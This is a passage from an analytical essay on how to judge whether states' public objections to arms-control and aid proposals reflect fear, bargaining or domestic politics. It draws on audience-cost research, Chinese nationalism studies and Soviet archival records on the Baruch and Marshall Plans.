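Jimmy Carter suffered politically at home for his handling of the Iran hostage crisis. But in January 1980, three months before he publicly threatened military action, 58 per cent of Americans already thought he should have been tougher. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that his deeds had fallen short of his threats. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge, no pollster asked that precise question.

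The case closest to a containment charge is India's border dispute with China. In September 1959 Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published his government's angry correspondence with Beijing. When he considered a territorial swap, he reportedly told a colleague that he would no longer be prime minister if he gave China the land. Richard Ned Lebow, a political scientist, concluded that Nehru had become a prisoner of the passions he had stirred up. Snyder and Borghard argue instead that Nehru dominated Indian politics, and that at the end of 1960, when public interest in the border had died down, he ordered the forward deployments that led to war. In their view he was hawkish all along, and the remark about losing office was disingenuous. If they are right, Nehru overstated the pressure on him even in private.

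They do accept that his publicity persuaded Indians that China was an aggressor, which led them to oppose concessions on the merits. A containment charge could work the same way. Once a government has convinced its public that a treaty would bind the country hand and foot, people will object to the treaty itself, whether or not they care about their leader's consistency. The leader can overcome this objection by persuading them that the terms have changed, which is easier for a government that controls the newspapers.

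The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar conclusion in 2012 after studying older crises between great powers. As Slantchev restates his argument, democratic leaders prefer not to tie their hands, their opponents ignore it when they do, and other factors explain the outcomes better. Reading notes on the debate, *Audience costs*, quote Trachtenberg on the Eastern Crisis of 1877–78, when Britain confronted Russia over its war with Turkey. It made no difference whether voters would have let the British prime minister, Disraeli, retreat, because he had no interest in retreating without satisfactory terms. On the Russian side, the officials responsible for the failed policy were able to limit the damage to themselves at home.

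Slantchev replied that the theory doesn't specify which regimes can create audience costs, so Trachtenberg was attacking a claim that isn't part of it. That seems too generous to the theory, since Fearon gave a democracy as his example of a state with a stronger audience. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share the critics' doubts about the theory but argue that case studies are a poor way to test it. Their objection is a good one, because a leader who expects a heavy penalty will avoid bluffs that risk it, so the archives would contain few punished bluffs even if the penalty were real.

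Both camps' arguments support a modest rule, that a vague charge commits a leader to very little because he can always say that the final terms were not the ones he meant. Snyder and Borghard list other ways out, such as pointing to a concession on another issue or deferring to a neutral party. The charge "This treaty is containment" leaves all of these open, while a specific pledge such as "We will never admit a foreign inspector" leaves fewer.

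### Leaders without competitive elections

Putnam thought dictators would find it harder than democratic leaders to convince foreigners that pressure at home constrained them, because foreigners assume that a secure dictator can sign whatever he likes. Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that this view underestimates how many autocrats answer to somebody. In her account, a leader can create audience costs even without elections or a free press if people at home are able and willing to act together to punish him, if they think worse of him for backing down than for never having taken a stand, and if foreigners can see that punishment is possible.

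Weeks focuses on whether senior officials can safely plot against the leader. An official will join a plot only if he expects enough others to join, and he will keep quiet if the leader controls the secret police. It also matters whether officials would keep their jobs after the leader fell. Nikita Khrushchev lost power in 1964 because he did not control the KGB, whose cooperation the plotters had secured, and nearly all his top officials kept their posts. Joseph Stalin could arrest or kill any official who objected. Weeks concludes that leaders of stable single-party states, military juntas and monarchies where the ruling family governs together can generate audience costs, while personal dictators and kings who rule alone generally cannot. She also expects foreigners to find it hard to judge any regime less than about three years old.

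When she separated the types of autocracy in her statistics on military disputes, democracies had no significant advantage over most of them in showing resolve. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* also looks beyond regime type. It estimates a separate audience cost for each country and finds that a free press, the rules for appointing or removing the leader, and historical rivalries all matter.

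By Weeks's reasoning, China's leaders should be accountable because China is a single-party state. But her reasoning depends on who controls appointments and the security services, and China abolished its two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, under Xi Jinping. The more firmly one man controls them, the less a public charge commits him. An analyst should therefore ask who in Beijing could make Xi regret signing a restraint agreement. Public anger about foreign bullying matters to him if rivals in the leadership could use it.

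Weeks's argument also affects how to read private records. If a leader's audience is a politburo, he may voice alarm even behind closed doors to protect himself from colleagues who would call him soft.

### When Beijing allows the crowd to shout

Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist who studies Chinese nationalism, proposed another way for an autocracy to show that it can't easily back down. In *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013), she argued that allowing protests against a foreign power is risky, because a crowd can turn on its own government and is hard to disperse. Allowing a protest therefore makes it harder for the government to make concessions, while preventing one leaves it room to compromise. Beijing let students march on American diplomatic buildings after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but it kept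 would-be protesters off the streets after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided in 2001. Weiss found that these choices affected American officials' beliefs about Chinese resolve.

Governments can use online anger in a similar way at less risk. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, reconstructs the 2012 standoff in which China took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef that the Philippines also claims. He argues that a wave of online nationalism drew foreign attention to China's threats and helped deter Manila from resisting. The authorities also visibly managed the anger, which assured the Philippines that China would hold back if Manila did.

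Beijing knows that foreigners follow Chinese public opinion. According to the Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, many foreign governments now routinely monitor Chinese sentiment online, and Beijing often says that popular nationalism limits its room for compromise, although the Communist Party has extensive means of controlling opinion. In Putnam's model, leaders bargain at a domestic table as well as an international one, but here the leader also decides how loudly the people at the domestic table may speak. The public's anger may be sincere, but the government has usually chosen to let foreigners see it.

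A loud media campaign can also make it easier for a government to back down. The University of Notre Dame's *The Dog That Barks* (2018), a notice for a lecture by the political scientist Frances Yaping Wang, outlines her study of 19 Chinese diplomatic crises over territory. In 2016 an international tribunal ruled on the Philippines' case against China over the South China Sea. Wang interprets Beijing's media campaign about the case as an attempt to calm a militant public and make room for a moderate policy. After such a campaign, people may feel that their government has stood up for them and demand less of it.

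China did not escalate soon after its campaign of hostile articles in 2016, but governments also use such campaigns to prepare people for a fight. An analyst can learn little from the number of articles without comparing it with what the government does next.

### Chinese respondents on tough words and backing down

Two sets of survey experiments measured how Chinese citizens react when their government talks tough and then does little. Researchers randomly gave respondents different versions of a scenario and compared the approval each version produced.

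Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two survey experiments in China about the country's territorial and maritime disputes. One described a hypothetical crisis, and the other selectively reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had first explicitly threatened force, as Fearon's theory would predict even under one-party rule. But they approved of bluster, or vague threats that came to nothing. Approval of restraint also rose when they presented it as a step towards future success, or reminded people of past injustices by foreign powers.

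Most containment charges resemble the bluster. The speaker accuses a foreign power and promises that China will never submit, but names no act that the government must then perform. If ordinary people reward such talk and don't mind when nothing follows, the charge does the speaker almost no harm at home and may even be popular. In the earlier example, the audience cost is then close to zero, and a leader who is bargaining makes the charge as readily as one who is afraid. Containment charges also draw on the theme of foreign injustice, which can help a government explain why it is holding back.

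In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) asked how a Chinese government might retreat despite popular opposition. Their 2015 survey presented a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan and varied how China's leaders avoided using force. The responses suggested that leaders could calm the public by threatening economic sanctions instead, invoking China's identity as a peaceful nation, accepting United Nations mediation or stressing the economic cost of war. An American military threat risked making respondents more hostile and retreat more difficult.

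So Beijing could probably sign a restraint proposal after denouncing it, especially if the final version came from the United Nations, but would find it harder to sign under an American ultimatum. *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* (Tønnesson, 2023) finds a similar pattern in China's conduct over three decades, in the South China Sea and elsewhere. China has tended to back down when it risked a major conflict, while still using harsh rhetoric.

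These experiments are a limited guide to the leadership. Respondents who disapprove cannot vote anyone out, and they may be wary of criticising the government at all. The scenarios also concern territory and military force, while people may judge a technology agreement more as they judge a trade dispute, for which the only evidence is American. *Trade Rage*, a survey experiment on tariffs, found that Americans rated a president lower for threatening to raise them but generally supported his backing down. If people in China reacted the same way to a dispute over technology limits, the leaders would face even less disapproval for backing down than the territorial experiments imply.

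### Signs of a speech meant for home

If a charge is meant mainly for people at home, it should be more prominent in the home language than abroad. An analyst can compare what state media tell domestic readers with what the same government publishes in English or tells foreign envoys that week. A complaint that features heavily on the evening news but is missing from the diplomatic note is probably for domestic use. One that appears mainly in English is aimed at the leading state or at third countries. In 1963 the comparison would have shown no clear difference, since Beijing pressed its complaint about the test ban both at home and with foreign visitors. Few scholars have applied this method systematically. In *Constructing Imagined Communities*, a student project comparing China's internal and external propaganda about the 2019 Hong Kong protests, Wu notes that researchers rarely offer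 evidence of this kind.

The censors' conduct is harder to interpret. If they delete calls for protest and tone down the angriest posts while the foreign ministry is still complaining, the leaders probably want to keep an agreement possible. If they let the anger spread, the leaders may be making it harder for themselves to back down, seeking leverage or, as in Wang's example, letting people vent before a compromise. Timing helps to distinguish these motives. Anger that the authorities allow just before a negotiating round and suppress once the round ends looks like leverage. A government that has decided to refuse has less reason to suppress it.

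Closed meetings have no mass audience, so if officials drop the charge there, they probably meant it for the public. If they repeat it, they are less likely to have meant it for the public, but the charge may still be either sincere or diplomatically useful, like Chen Yi's complaint to Pakistan's ambassador in 1963. Repetition is also weaker evidence of sincerity if the officials are junior and expect their superiors to read the minutes.

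The most useful test may be for the leading state to offer to present the same terms differently. It could agree to call inspections "technical exchanges", let a neutral government announce the text, or accept a preamble affirming every country's right to develop. These changes would help a leader who only needs to avoid looking weak at home, but not one who fears what inspectors will see. A leader who is bargaining will want something more substantial.

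The table starts from the analyst's probabilities in the earlier example, which were 0.40 for fear, 0.35 for leverage and 0.25 for a home audience. Each cell gives an illustrative figure for how likely the observation would be if that explanation were true, followed by the explanation's updated probability.

| What the analyst sees | Fear | Leverage | Home audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials repeat the charge in closed talks | 0.80 → 0.500 | 0.70 → 0.383 | 0.30 → 0.117 |
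| The state accepts new wording on the same terms | 0.10 → 0.125 | 0.30 → 0.328 | 0.70 → 0.547 |
| The state rejects new wording on the same terms | 0.90 → 0.529 | 0.70 → 0.360 | 0.30 → 0.110 |

If the state repeats the charge in private, the probability that it is speaking to a home audience falls by more than half, but the odds of fear against leverage rise only from 1.14:1 to 1.31:1. Rejection of the new wording distinguishes fear from leverage only slightly better, since both a frightened state and a bargaining one have reason to refuse. Acceptance is more informative, because a state that fears the terms themselves is unlikely to accept them. But a state may sign intending to evade the terms, so the analyst should also watch whether it admits the inspectors.

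## Did Soviet leaders say in private what they said in public about Western offers in 1946 and 1947?

A Western diplomat in 1946 could compare a Soviet speech only with what Soviet officials told him in closed meetings, which might also have been for show. Historians can now read some of what those officials wrote to one another about two American offers that Moscow publicly denounced as bids for domination. The Baruch Plan of 1946, a restraint proposal from the only country that had the bomb, called for international control of atomic energy. The Marshall Plan of 1947 offered aid to rebuild Europe and did not limit weapons, but Soviet leaders made much the same charge against it, and their private papers on it are unusually full.

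### The Baruch Plan in public

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* traces the idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal report of that March, largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The Authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a weapon, starting with uranium mining, and would license and inspect other atomic activities. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The plan would take effect in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were operating.

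The order of the stages mattered a great deal in Moscow. If the arrangement had broken down halfway, foreign inspectors would already have mapped the Soviet Union's uranium deposits and laboratories, while the Americans would still have had their bombs and the knowledge to make more. American officials wanted this order because, according to the US Energy Department's history, published by OSTI, they thought Soviet troops threatened Europe as American forces went home, and they refused to give up the bomb without adequate controls.

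Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, reversed the order by proposing a convention under which countries would destroy all their atomic weapons within three months, as Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021), which is friendly to Moscow, recounts. The Americans would have disarmed first, without international inspectors checking whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. On 24 July he told a closed UN meeting that his government would not accept Baruch's plan. The website's companion article, *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), adds that the new body would have decided by majority vote and that the United States had the majority.

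Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, made the containment charge most plainly on 29 October, when he told the General Assembly that the plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly. He warned that if one side had atomic bombs, "atomic bombs, and perhaps something else, may be found on the other side". Time magazine reported the monopoly charge but added the word "falsely".

The charge was partly true. The plan's stated purpose was to end the United States' monopoly, but the United States would have kept it through the early stages. Soviet spokesmen were still making this charge in later debates. According to a summary in a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand, they argued that the plan "postponed everything essential" by making the elimination of the bomb wait on a series of difficult conditions.

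The Soviet delegate took no part in discussing the Commission's draft report in December (United Nations, 1946). On 31 December ten members voted for the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union's stated reason was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Energy Department's history puts more weight on Moscow's unwillingness to give up its veto.

### What Molotov and Stalin wrote to each other

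*The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020), by the historian David Holloway, examines a set of cables from Stalin's personal files. Most date from the last three months of 1946, when Stalin was resting at Sochi and Molotov was in New York. The cables are mainly about how to present the Soviet position.

Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, had already raised that problem. On 12 October he wrote to Molotov and to Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, urging them to give up the delegation's "passive defense". He thought the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. He was not asking them to accept Baruch's plan, and a scientist writing to the head of the bomb project was unlikely to suggest stopping the project.

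Stalin soon changed his public tone. In written answers to the head of the United Press, published on 29 October, he said that Russia had no atomic bomb and that strict international control was necessary (Baillie, 1946). A Soviet expert had earlier signed a UN report calling control "technologically feasible", which led *The Spectator* to wonder in *Towards Atomic Control* (1946) whether Russian policy was changing.

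In private, Molotov gave a less hopeful reason. On 7 November, in *Cable No. 198* (1946), he told Stalin that the American press was "bombarding" the Soviet plan because it contained nothing about international control. He therefore suggested adding a call for permanent control and special inspection bodies "in the system of the Security Council", where the Soviet Union had a veto and could probably have blocked any finding against itself.

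Stalin agreed two days later in *Incoming Cable No. 2030* (1946), signed with the code name Druzhkov. He accepted that control of a ban on the military use of atomic energy "can and should be constant". But he wanted control of other weapons to be separate and temporary, because once the reductions were complete, further control would be "not to our advantage". He also preferred to attach the American text on inspection to the Soviet proposal, so that the proposal could pass as a joint one. He added that speakers should stress that the Soviet Union had never misused its veto.

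These cables show that the Soviet Union accepted inspection in November 1946 after Molotov proposed the change to repair a weak argument. An American official who saw only the public concession might have concluded that Soviet fears had eased. Stalin's acceptance may still have been sincere, since he had no reason to deceive Molotov about it in a secret cable. But he was accepting a kind of inspection he could expect to be able to block.

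The table compares the objections.

| Objection or claim | In public | In private |
|---|---|---|
| The plan preserves an American monopoly | Molotov, October 1946 | Missing from the cables in which he planned the speech and the new point on inspection |
| A ban must come before control | Gromyko, June 1946, and the December abstention | In Molotov's draft proposal of October 1946 and a secret directive of 1948 |
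| A control body would serve the Americans and British | Implied by the defence of the veto | Explicit in the directive of 1948 |
| Lasting inspection of other weapons would hurt Moscow | Not admitted | Stalin, November 1946 |

The Digital Archive's *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948) instructed Soviet delegates on a proposal to give each country a quota of atomic production. Someone wrote "approved" on it by hand. Its drafters warned that an international control body "will certainly be turned into a tool of the Anglo-Americans against the USSR", and an editor then inserted two conditions by hand, that there was no ban on atomic weapons and that the other side had many bombs. Because these were confidential instructions, not written to impress foreign readers, they are fair evidence that the suspicion was more than a talking point. They are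 weaker evidence for 1946, because by 1948 the two sides had quarrelled over much else. The drafters also wrote of "all peace-loving peoples", which suggests that they no longer used different language in private and in public.

Molotov and Stalin had settled the substance of Molotov's proposal face to face. When Molotov asked Stalin to approve it in *Cable Nos. 97-98* (1946), he said he would talk about the veto, the bomb and disarmament "as we spoke about" during an earlier visit. Two men who agreed that the plan was a trap had no need to cable it to each other, so the lack of any mention of monopoly in the 1946 cables doesn't show that Molotov didn't mean what he said.

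### What the Soviet bomb implies

Stalin began a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. He would probably have refused almost any plan that stopped the programme, whether or not he thought Baruch's was a trick. Holloway quotes Gromyko as saying, some forty years later, that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his. Holloway also concludes that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. It made sense for him to criticise the plan and offer a respectable alternative even if he thought agreement impossible or undesirable.

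The refusal is therefore poor evidence of what Stalin thought of the plan, just as China's refusal in 1963 was poor evidence of what its leaders thought. But the secret programme also gave him a reason to dislike the stages, because inspectors would have found his mines and laboratories in the first year or two, before he had anything to bargain with. It seems likely that he sincerely believed the plan would keep the Soviet Union inferior for as long as the stages lasted, and equally likely that he would have refused a fairer plan.

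Nobody tested this at the time. American officials disagreed about the veto, but according to the Energy Department's history they never considered conceding anything on the Authority or the stages. An offer to give up some bombs at the start, in return for early inspection, might have shown whether the order of the stages was the real obstacle. There was an opening for a private conversation. On 20 November Dekanozov (1946), the deputy foreign minister, reported to Stalin that the American ambassador, Walter Bedell Smith, had spoken of Truman's interest in atomic control and wanted to meet once Stalin returned from Sochi. The published cables include no record of such a meeting.

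### The Novikov telegram

On 27 September 1946, between Gromyko's refusal and Molotov's speech, Nikolai Novikov, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, sent Molotov a long secret report on American policy. He wrote that the United States was striving for world supremacy and preparing for war, with the Soviet Union as the likely enemy. The report looks like strong evidence of sincere fear, because an experienced diplomat was telling his minister in confidence that the Americans were as dangerous as Soviet newspapers claimed.

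Novikov later said that Molotov had shaped the telegram. If so, it expressed the foreign minister's own opinions under the ambassador's signature, and we can't use it to judge whether events in Washington had persuaded an observer on the spot. It still shows that Molotov wanted this view on file. He may have believed it, expected Stalin to like it, or wanted to give Soviet diplomats a line to follow.

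An analyst risks counting one witness twice. Suppose she starts with the earlier odds of 1.14 to one in favour of fear, and judges an alarmed statement three times as probable from a frightened leadership as from one seeking leverage. If she has one confidential warning from Molotov and another from Novikov, she multiplies by three twice and reaches about 10 to one. If Molotov was behind both, she should multiply only once, which gives 3.4 to one. Even that is too high, since a minister who orders an alarming report may be preparing a case rather than recording a worry.

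Novikov's account of who wrote the telegram also deserves some caution. By the time he gave it, the telegram had become embarrassing, which gave him a reason to share the blame. But his account is plausible, because Soviet diplomats had seen many colleagues purged in the 1930s and knew the risk of contradicting the minister.

Soviet conduct over the following months suggests that the leadership did not take the telegram literally. *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky, 1994) describes little change in the Soviet tone before the summer of 1947. In February the Soviet side broke a deadlock in talks on Korea by accepting American proposals. In March Truman asked Congress for aid to Greece and Turkey against "totalitarian regimes", and in April the Soviet consul in New York reported that 70 to 80 per cent of Americans opposed it. When a conference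 on Germany failed in Moscow that spring, Stalin told the American secretary of state, George Marshall, that these were only the first skirmishes on the way to a compromise.

Parrish reads this as a real hope for limited cooperation. Another historian, Kathryn Weathersby, thinks Stalin never wanted a united Korea and that his negotiators were not very serious. Even on her reading, Stalin thought the talks worth continuing until July 1947. So either he did not share the view in Novikov's telegram, or he did and still expected to make deals with the Americans.

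### The Marshall Plan, from the speech to the instructions

On 5 June 1947 Marshall offered American help for European recovery, in vague terms, and asked the Europeans to draw up a joint programme. Four days later Novikov cabled Moscow that he could already see the outlines of "a Western European bloc directed against us". Molotov's first reaction is harder to establish, because the surviving evidence is his underlined Russian copy of the speech. He marked Marshall's warning about the American economy, his promise that the policy was not directed against any country, and the requirement that the Europeans take the initiative. These markings have one advantage over speeches and memoranda as evidence of his views, because he did not make them to impress anyone. Parrish tentatively infers from them that Molotov suspected a hostile purpose but still saw a chance of credits.

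In the second week of June the deputy foreign minister, Jacob Malik, asked the British and French envoys in Moscow how much money the Americans meant to offer and on what conditions. They told him nothing new. On 21 June the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, agreed to attend a meeting with Britain and France in Paris. The next day Molotov told the governments of Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia that it was desirable for them to take part too. Soviet leaders would hardly have encouraged their allies to take part if they had already decided the plan was a trap.

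Molotov had also asked the economist Evgenii Varga for an assessment. In a report dated 24 June, Varga forecast an American slump, with output falling by a fifth and ten million people out of work. To avoid it, he argued, the United States had to export goods on credit, even to borrowers who could never repay, and it would try to extract "the maximum political benefits" in return. He expected its aims to include a united front of capitalist states over Germany, pressure to lift the "iron curtain", and an anti-Soviet bloc if Moscow refused. But his economic argument favoured bargaining, because if the Americans needed to lend, a patient negotiator might get the money without the conditions.

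On the same day Novikov sent a second, gloomier cable. He described the Marshall Plan as a subtler version of Truman's policy, designed to subordinate Europe to American capital and build an anti-Soviet alliance. He still recommended going to Paris, where he thought the Soviet Union should try to gain "a decisive role" in the programme, seek preference for the countries the war had damaged most, and raise German reparations again.

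Parrish warns that both men may have exaggerated their alarm. Novikov had reason to protect himself against a charge of insufficient vigilance, and Varga's critics were already attacking him for suggesting that capitalist governments could manage their economies. Later that year the Soviet press attacked Varga too, and he had to recant. If both men had a motive to sound alarmed, their alarm is weak evidence of what they believed. Their advice not to refuse outright is stronger evidence, because giving it carried some personal risk.

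Molotov wrote the instructions for Paris himself and sent them to Stalin. The delegation was to find out what the Americans would give and on what terms, and to ask for aid country by country instead of through a common European plan. It was to object to any condition that infringed sovereignty, or that kept Eastern Europe as a supplier of raw materials to Western industry. It was also to oppose any use of German resources without agreement on reparations and four-power control of the Ruhr.

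Parrish and Narinsky disagree about whether these instructions left room for agreement. Parrish thinks Soviet participation was still possible, and points to the more than 100 people Molotov took with him to Paris. Narinsky notes that the delegation had orders to block any assessment of the countries' resources by the meeting, and that the British and French wanted such an assessment, so no agreement was possible. I think the instructions allowed negotiation over money but not over economic planning. Moscow wanted something like Lend-Lease, the wartime American supply programme, which had not interfered with Soviet economic policy.

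### The walk-out and the order to the East Europeans

Molotov began mildly in Paris, which surprised a French diplomat. Early on 30 June he received a cable from Moscow with intelligence from London. The American under-secretary of state, Will Clayton, and British ministers had agreed that the plan would work through European committees for coal, steel and other industries, would operate outside the United Nations and would treat Germany as the key to recovery. They would also oppose reparations to the Soviet Union from current German production. That day Molotov told the meeting that it should not be drafting a general programme for Europe. By 1 July he was telling Stalin that he expected no joint decision.

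The intelligence was accurate on the main points, and the Soviet suspicion was better founded than Western statements suggested. The British and French foreign ministers, Ernest Bevin and Georges Bidault, had each told the American ambassador in Paris that they hoped the Soviet Union would refuse. They had invited Molotov mainly to head off criticism from the left at home. Bevin also told Clayton that Russia could not hold its satellites against the attraction of real help towards recovery. Stalin's government had informants in the British Foreign Office in 1947, whereas the Chinese leaders in 1963 had to guess what Washington was saying in private.

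Molotov left after warning in a closing speech that the Anglo-French plan "would split Europe into two groups of states". Moscow's line then changed several times in four days. On 5 July Soviet ambassadors gave foreign ministers in several capitals a statement condemning the plan as interference in European countries' affairs. The explanation sent to Romania's foreign minister is in the Digital Archive's *Telegram from the Soviet MFA addressed to Romanian Foreign Minister Tatarescu* (1947). The same day, Moscow sent Communist party leaders another message, advising them to attend the next conference, on 12 July, prevent a unanimous decision, and then walk out with as many other delegations as they could.

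The message to the parties contained the same objection as the statement to the ministers. In the version for Tito, the Yugoslav leader, Molotov described American credits as "intended to enslave you". He described the tactic only in the message to the parties.

On the night of 6 July Moscow asked the parties to delay their replies until 10 July. The next night it cancelled its earlier advice and told them to stay away, on the grounds that the sponsors would not change the plan and were preparing a Western bloc that included western Germany. Most complied, but the Czechoslovak government had already accepted. Its communist prime minister, Klement Gottwald, told the Soviet chargé d'affaires that his cabinet would not support a reversal.

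Stalin summoned a Czechoslovak delegation to Moscow on 9 July. He saw Gottwald alone first and, by Gottwald's account, furiously demanded that he cancel Czechoslovakia's attendance in Paris. He was calmer with the full delegation. He told them that the great powers were using credits as a pretext and "attempting to form a Western bloc and isolate the Soviet Union". He said that going to Paris even for a day would put Czechoslovakia "in a false light", and he called the matter a question of friendship. The Czechoslovak government withdrew on 11 July.

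### How the public charge compares with the private one

In September Andrei Vyshinsky, Molotov's deputy, told the United Nations that the Americans were exporting goods and capital to avert a depression, wanted economic and political control of the countries they helped, and meant to complete a bloc hostile to Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union (*Vyshinsky Speech to U.N. General Assembly*). Each of these claims had appeared in Varga's report or Novikov's cables in June. On the Marshall Plan, then, Soviet leaders said in public much of what officials had written in secret.

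In public, Soviet leaders left out the hope of credits that had brought them to Paris and their worry that Poland and Czechoslovakia might drift away if American money arrived. They could hardly mention their informants either. Each omission hid either weakness or self-interest, as one would expect from a government that chose its public arguments from among the things it privately believed.

Soviet leaders did make the argument about sovereignty in private. Molotov put it in his secret instructions as well as his speeches. Stalin told the Czechoslovaks that credits would endanger their economic and political sovereignty, at the same meeting where he overruled a decision of their cabinet. Repeating an objection in private does not prove that it is the real one, because officials can use their public language in private too. Stalin wanted to protect Soviet control over Eastern Europe, which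 Narinsky regards as Moscow's first priority.

The best evidence of real alarm is that Soviet conduct changed during those weeks in ways that hurt the Soviet Union. If Stalin had been after better terms, Varga's analysis gave him good reason to keep Molotov in Paris and wait for the Americans to need him. Instead he gave up any chance of loans for a ruined country and forced two allies that wanted to take part to withdraw. Narinsky calls the refusal a serious diplomatic blunder. In September Bidault told the former American secretary of state James Byrnes that Molotov had "chosen the only way to lose for sure". Molotov's departure had made things easier for the British and French, who had feared that Soviet participation would delay everything.

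Stalin's fear was not innocent, because he was afraid of losing a sphere of influence that his army had won and that some of the governments in it did not entirely want. Over the next year he removed the remaining non-communist parties from power there. Parrish sees the Soviet reaction as largely defensive but carried out by crude offensive means, and the evidence from June and July seems to support him. The order of 8 July does not by itself show that the motive was fear, since an ambitious state would also have wanted to keep Czechoslovakia out of the Paris conference. The confusion of the preceding three days is better evidence of a defensive reaction, because a government carrying out an old plan would not have had to countermand its own instructions.

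The Marshall Plan papers reveal more than the Baruch Plan papers. Stalin had decided to build a bomb before Baruch proposed anything, so the 1946 cables contain no point at which the offer could have changed his mind. In 1947 Soviet leaders made their decision after the offer, and the papers show officials moving from curiosity to refusal.

### The missing papers

Most of these documents are by men who reported to Stalin, and his own contributions are short. In late November 1946 Molotov asked him to approve a revised point on inspection. Stalin's entire answer, apart from a reference number, was "I agree" (*Incoming Cable No. 2151*, 1946). Parrish found Stalin's name on the distribution list for Varga's report but no evidence that he had read it, and could not tell whether Stalin had altered the instructions for Paris. Parrish also found no record of the Politburo's discussions, which he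 blamed on the closure of the Kremlin archive. The reversals of 5 to 8 July are known in such detail because Narinsky used cables from that archive.

Stalin's longest explanation of the refusal is in minutes that a member of the Czechoslovak delegation took on 9 July. Kaplan and Mastný introduced and analysed them in *Bohemia*. Historians found the minutes among the papers of a deputy prime minister in Prague, so no Soviet archivist could have removed anything from that copy. But Stalin was speaking to people whose decision he wanted to reverse, so he would have talked of isolation whether he believed in it or not, just as Chen Yi might have when he lobbied Pakistan.

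According to the writer Felix Chuyev, Molotov recalled in 1979 that the foreign ministry had first wanted all the socialist countries to take part in the Marshall Plan, but had then realised that they would become dependent on the Americans and get little in return. The first part of this account fits the cables of June 1947. The second part could be what he remembered, or it could be the official version repeated for thirty years.

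Russian officials opened much of the foreign ministry's archive in the early 1990s but kept most of the top leadership's papers closed, so historians have many documents by subordinates who needed to look vigilant and few by Stalin, who made the decisions. This probably makes the Soviet government look more uniformly alarmed than it was, and it may also hide calculation. Holloway, Parrish and Narinsky report no document in which a Soviet leader admits that he thought an American offer harmless and meant to denounce it anyway. But even if the fear was feigned, such an admission might have had only a one-in-five chance of surfacing. In that case, its absence lowers the odds that the fear was feigned by only a fifth.

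## What happened to such objections when the terms or the balance of power changed?

American officials never varied the main terms of the Baruch Plan, so nobody can say how Stalin would have answered a different version. Later disputes lasted years or decades, during which the proposals, the military balance and the people in charge all changed. An analyst can use these changes to test whether a trailing state objected out of fear or for leverage. One that objects out of fear should stop once the leading state removes the feature it fears, or once it has caught up and the feature can no longer hold it back. One that objects for leverage should stop when objecting no longer gains it anything, even if the proposal has not changed.

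The test works best when only one thing changes at a time.

| What changes | A fearful state | A bargaining state |
|---|---|---|
| The leading state removes the feared clause and remains open to other concessions | Stops objecting | Keeps objecting, perhaps to another clause |
| The leading state keeps the clause and will plainly concede nothing more | Keeps objecting | Stops objecting |

Suppose the analyst starts again with probabilities of 0.40 for fear, 0.35 for leverage and 0.25 for a home audience. The leading state deletes the clause and the complaints stop. She puts the probability that they would stop at 0.70 if the trailing state was afraid, 0.25 if it wanted leverage, and 0.35 if its leaders were speaking to people at home, who might see the deletion as a victory. The probability of fear rises to 0.62. If the leading state also granted a trade deal that month, a state that wanted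 leverage would have had its own reason to stop complaining. She raises the 0.25 to 0.65, and the probability of fear rises only to 0.47. These figures are illustrative, but real negotiations usually change several things at once.

The test can also fail when the trailing state fears something other than what it complains about. If the leading state resolves the stated complaint, the real fear remains, and the trailing state will find a new complaint, just as a bargaining state would. A fear can also fade while the proposal stays the same, because the trailing state has found its own way to counter the threat.

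### Inspectors and spies

At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Khrushchev told him the plan, known as Open Skies, was a way to spy on the Soviet Union. Within a year, American U-2 aircraft were photographing Soviet territory without permission.

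The charge had some truth in the test-ban talks too. Burr and Montford find that American thinking about inspection owed a good deal to the belief that it would open up Soviet society. In January 1959 Eisenhower and his advisers discussed how important it was to the "Free World" to place "qualified observers" inside the Soviet Union. A Soviet official who suspected that these observers had a purpose beyond catching cheats would have been right, though they would not have been spies in the usual sense.

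Inspection also had a technical purpose. Seismographs could detect underground explosions, but analysts could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so inspectors needed to be able to visit the site. In 1958 experts from both sides agreed on a network of 170 monitoring posts. New American data then suggested that many more Soviet earthquakes would resemble explosions than the experts had supposed, which meant more visits. The Soviet delegation called the data a diversion, and it was right to doubt them. American Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that the error was not discovered for several years.

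The two governments then spent four years arguing about the number of visits a year.

| Date | American and British position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 1959 | American officials discuss a budget of 100 among themselves | A fixed number, with "no large number" necessary |
| 1960 to mid-1961 | About 20 | Three |
| Late 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
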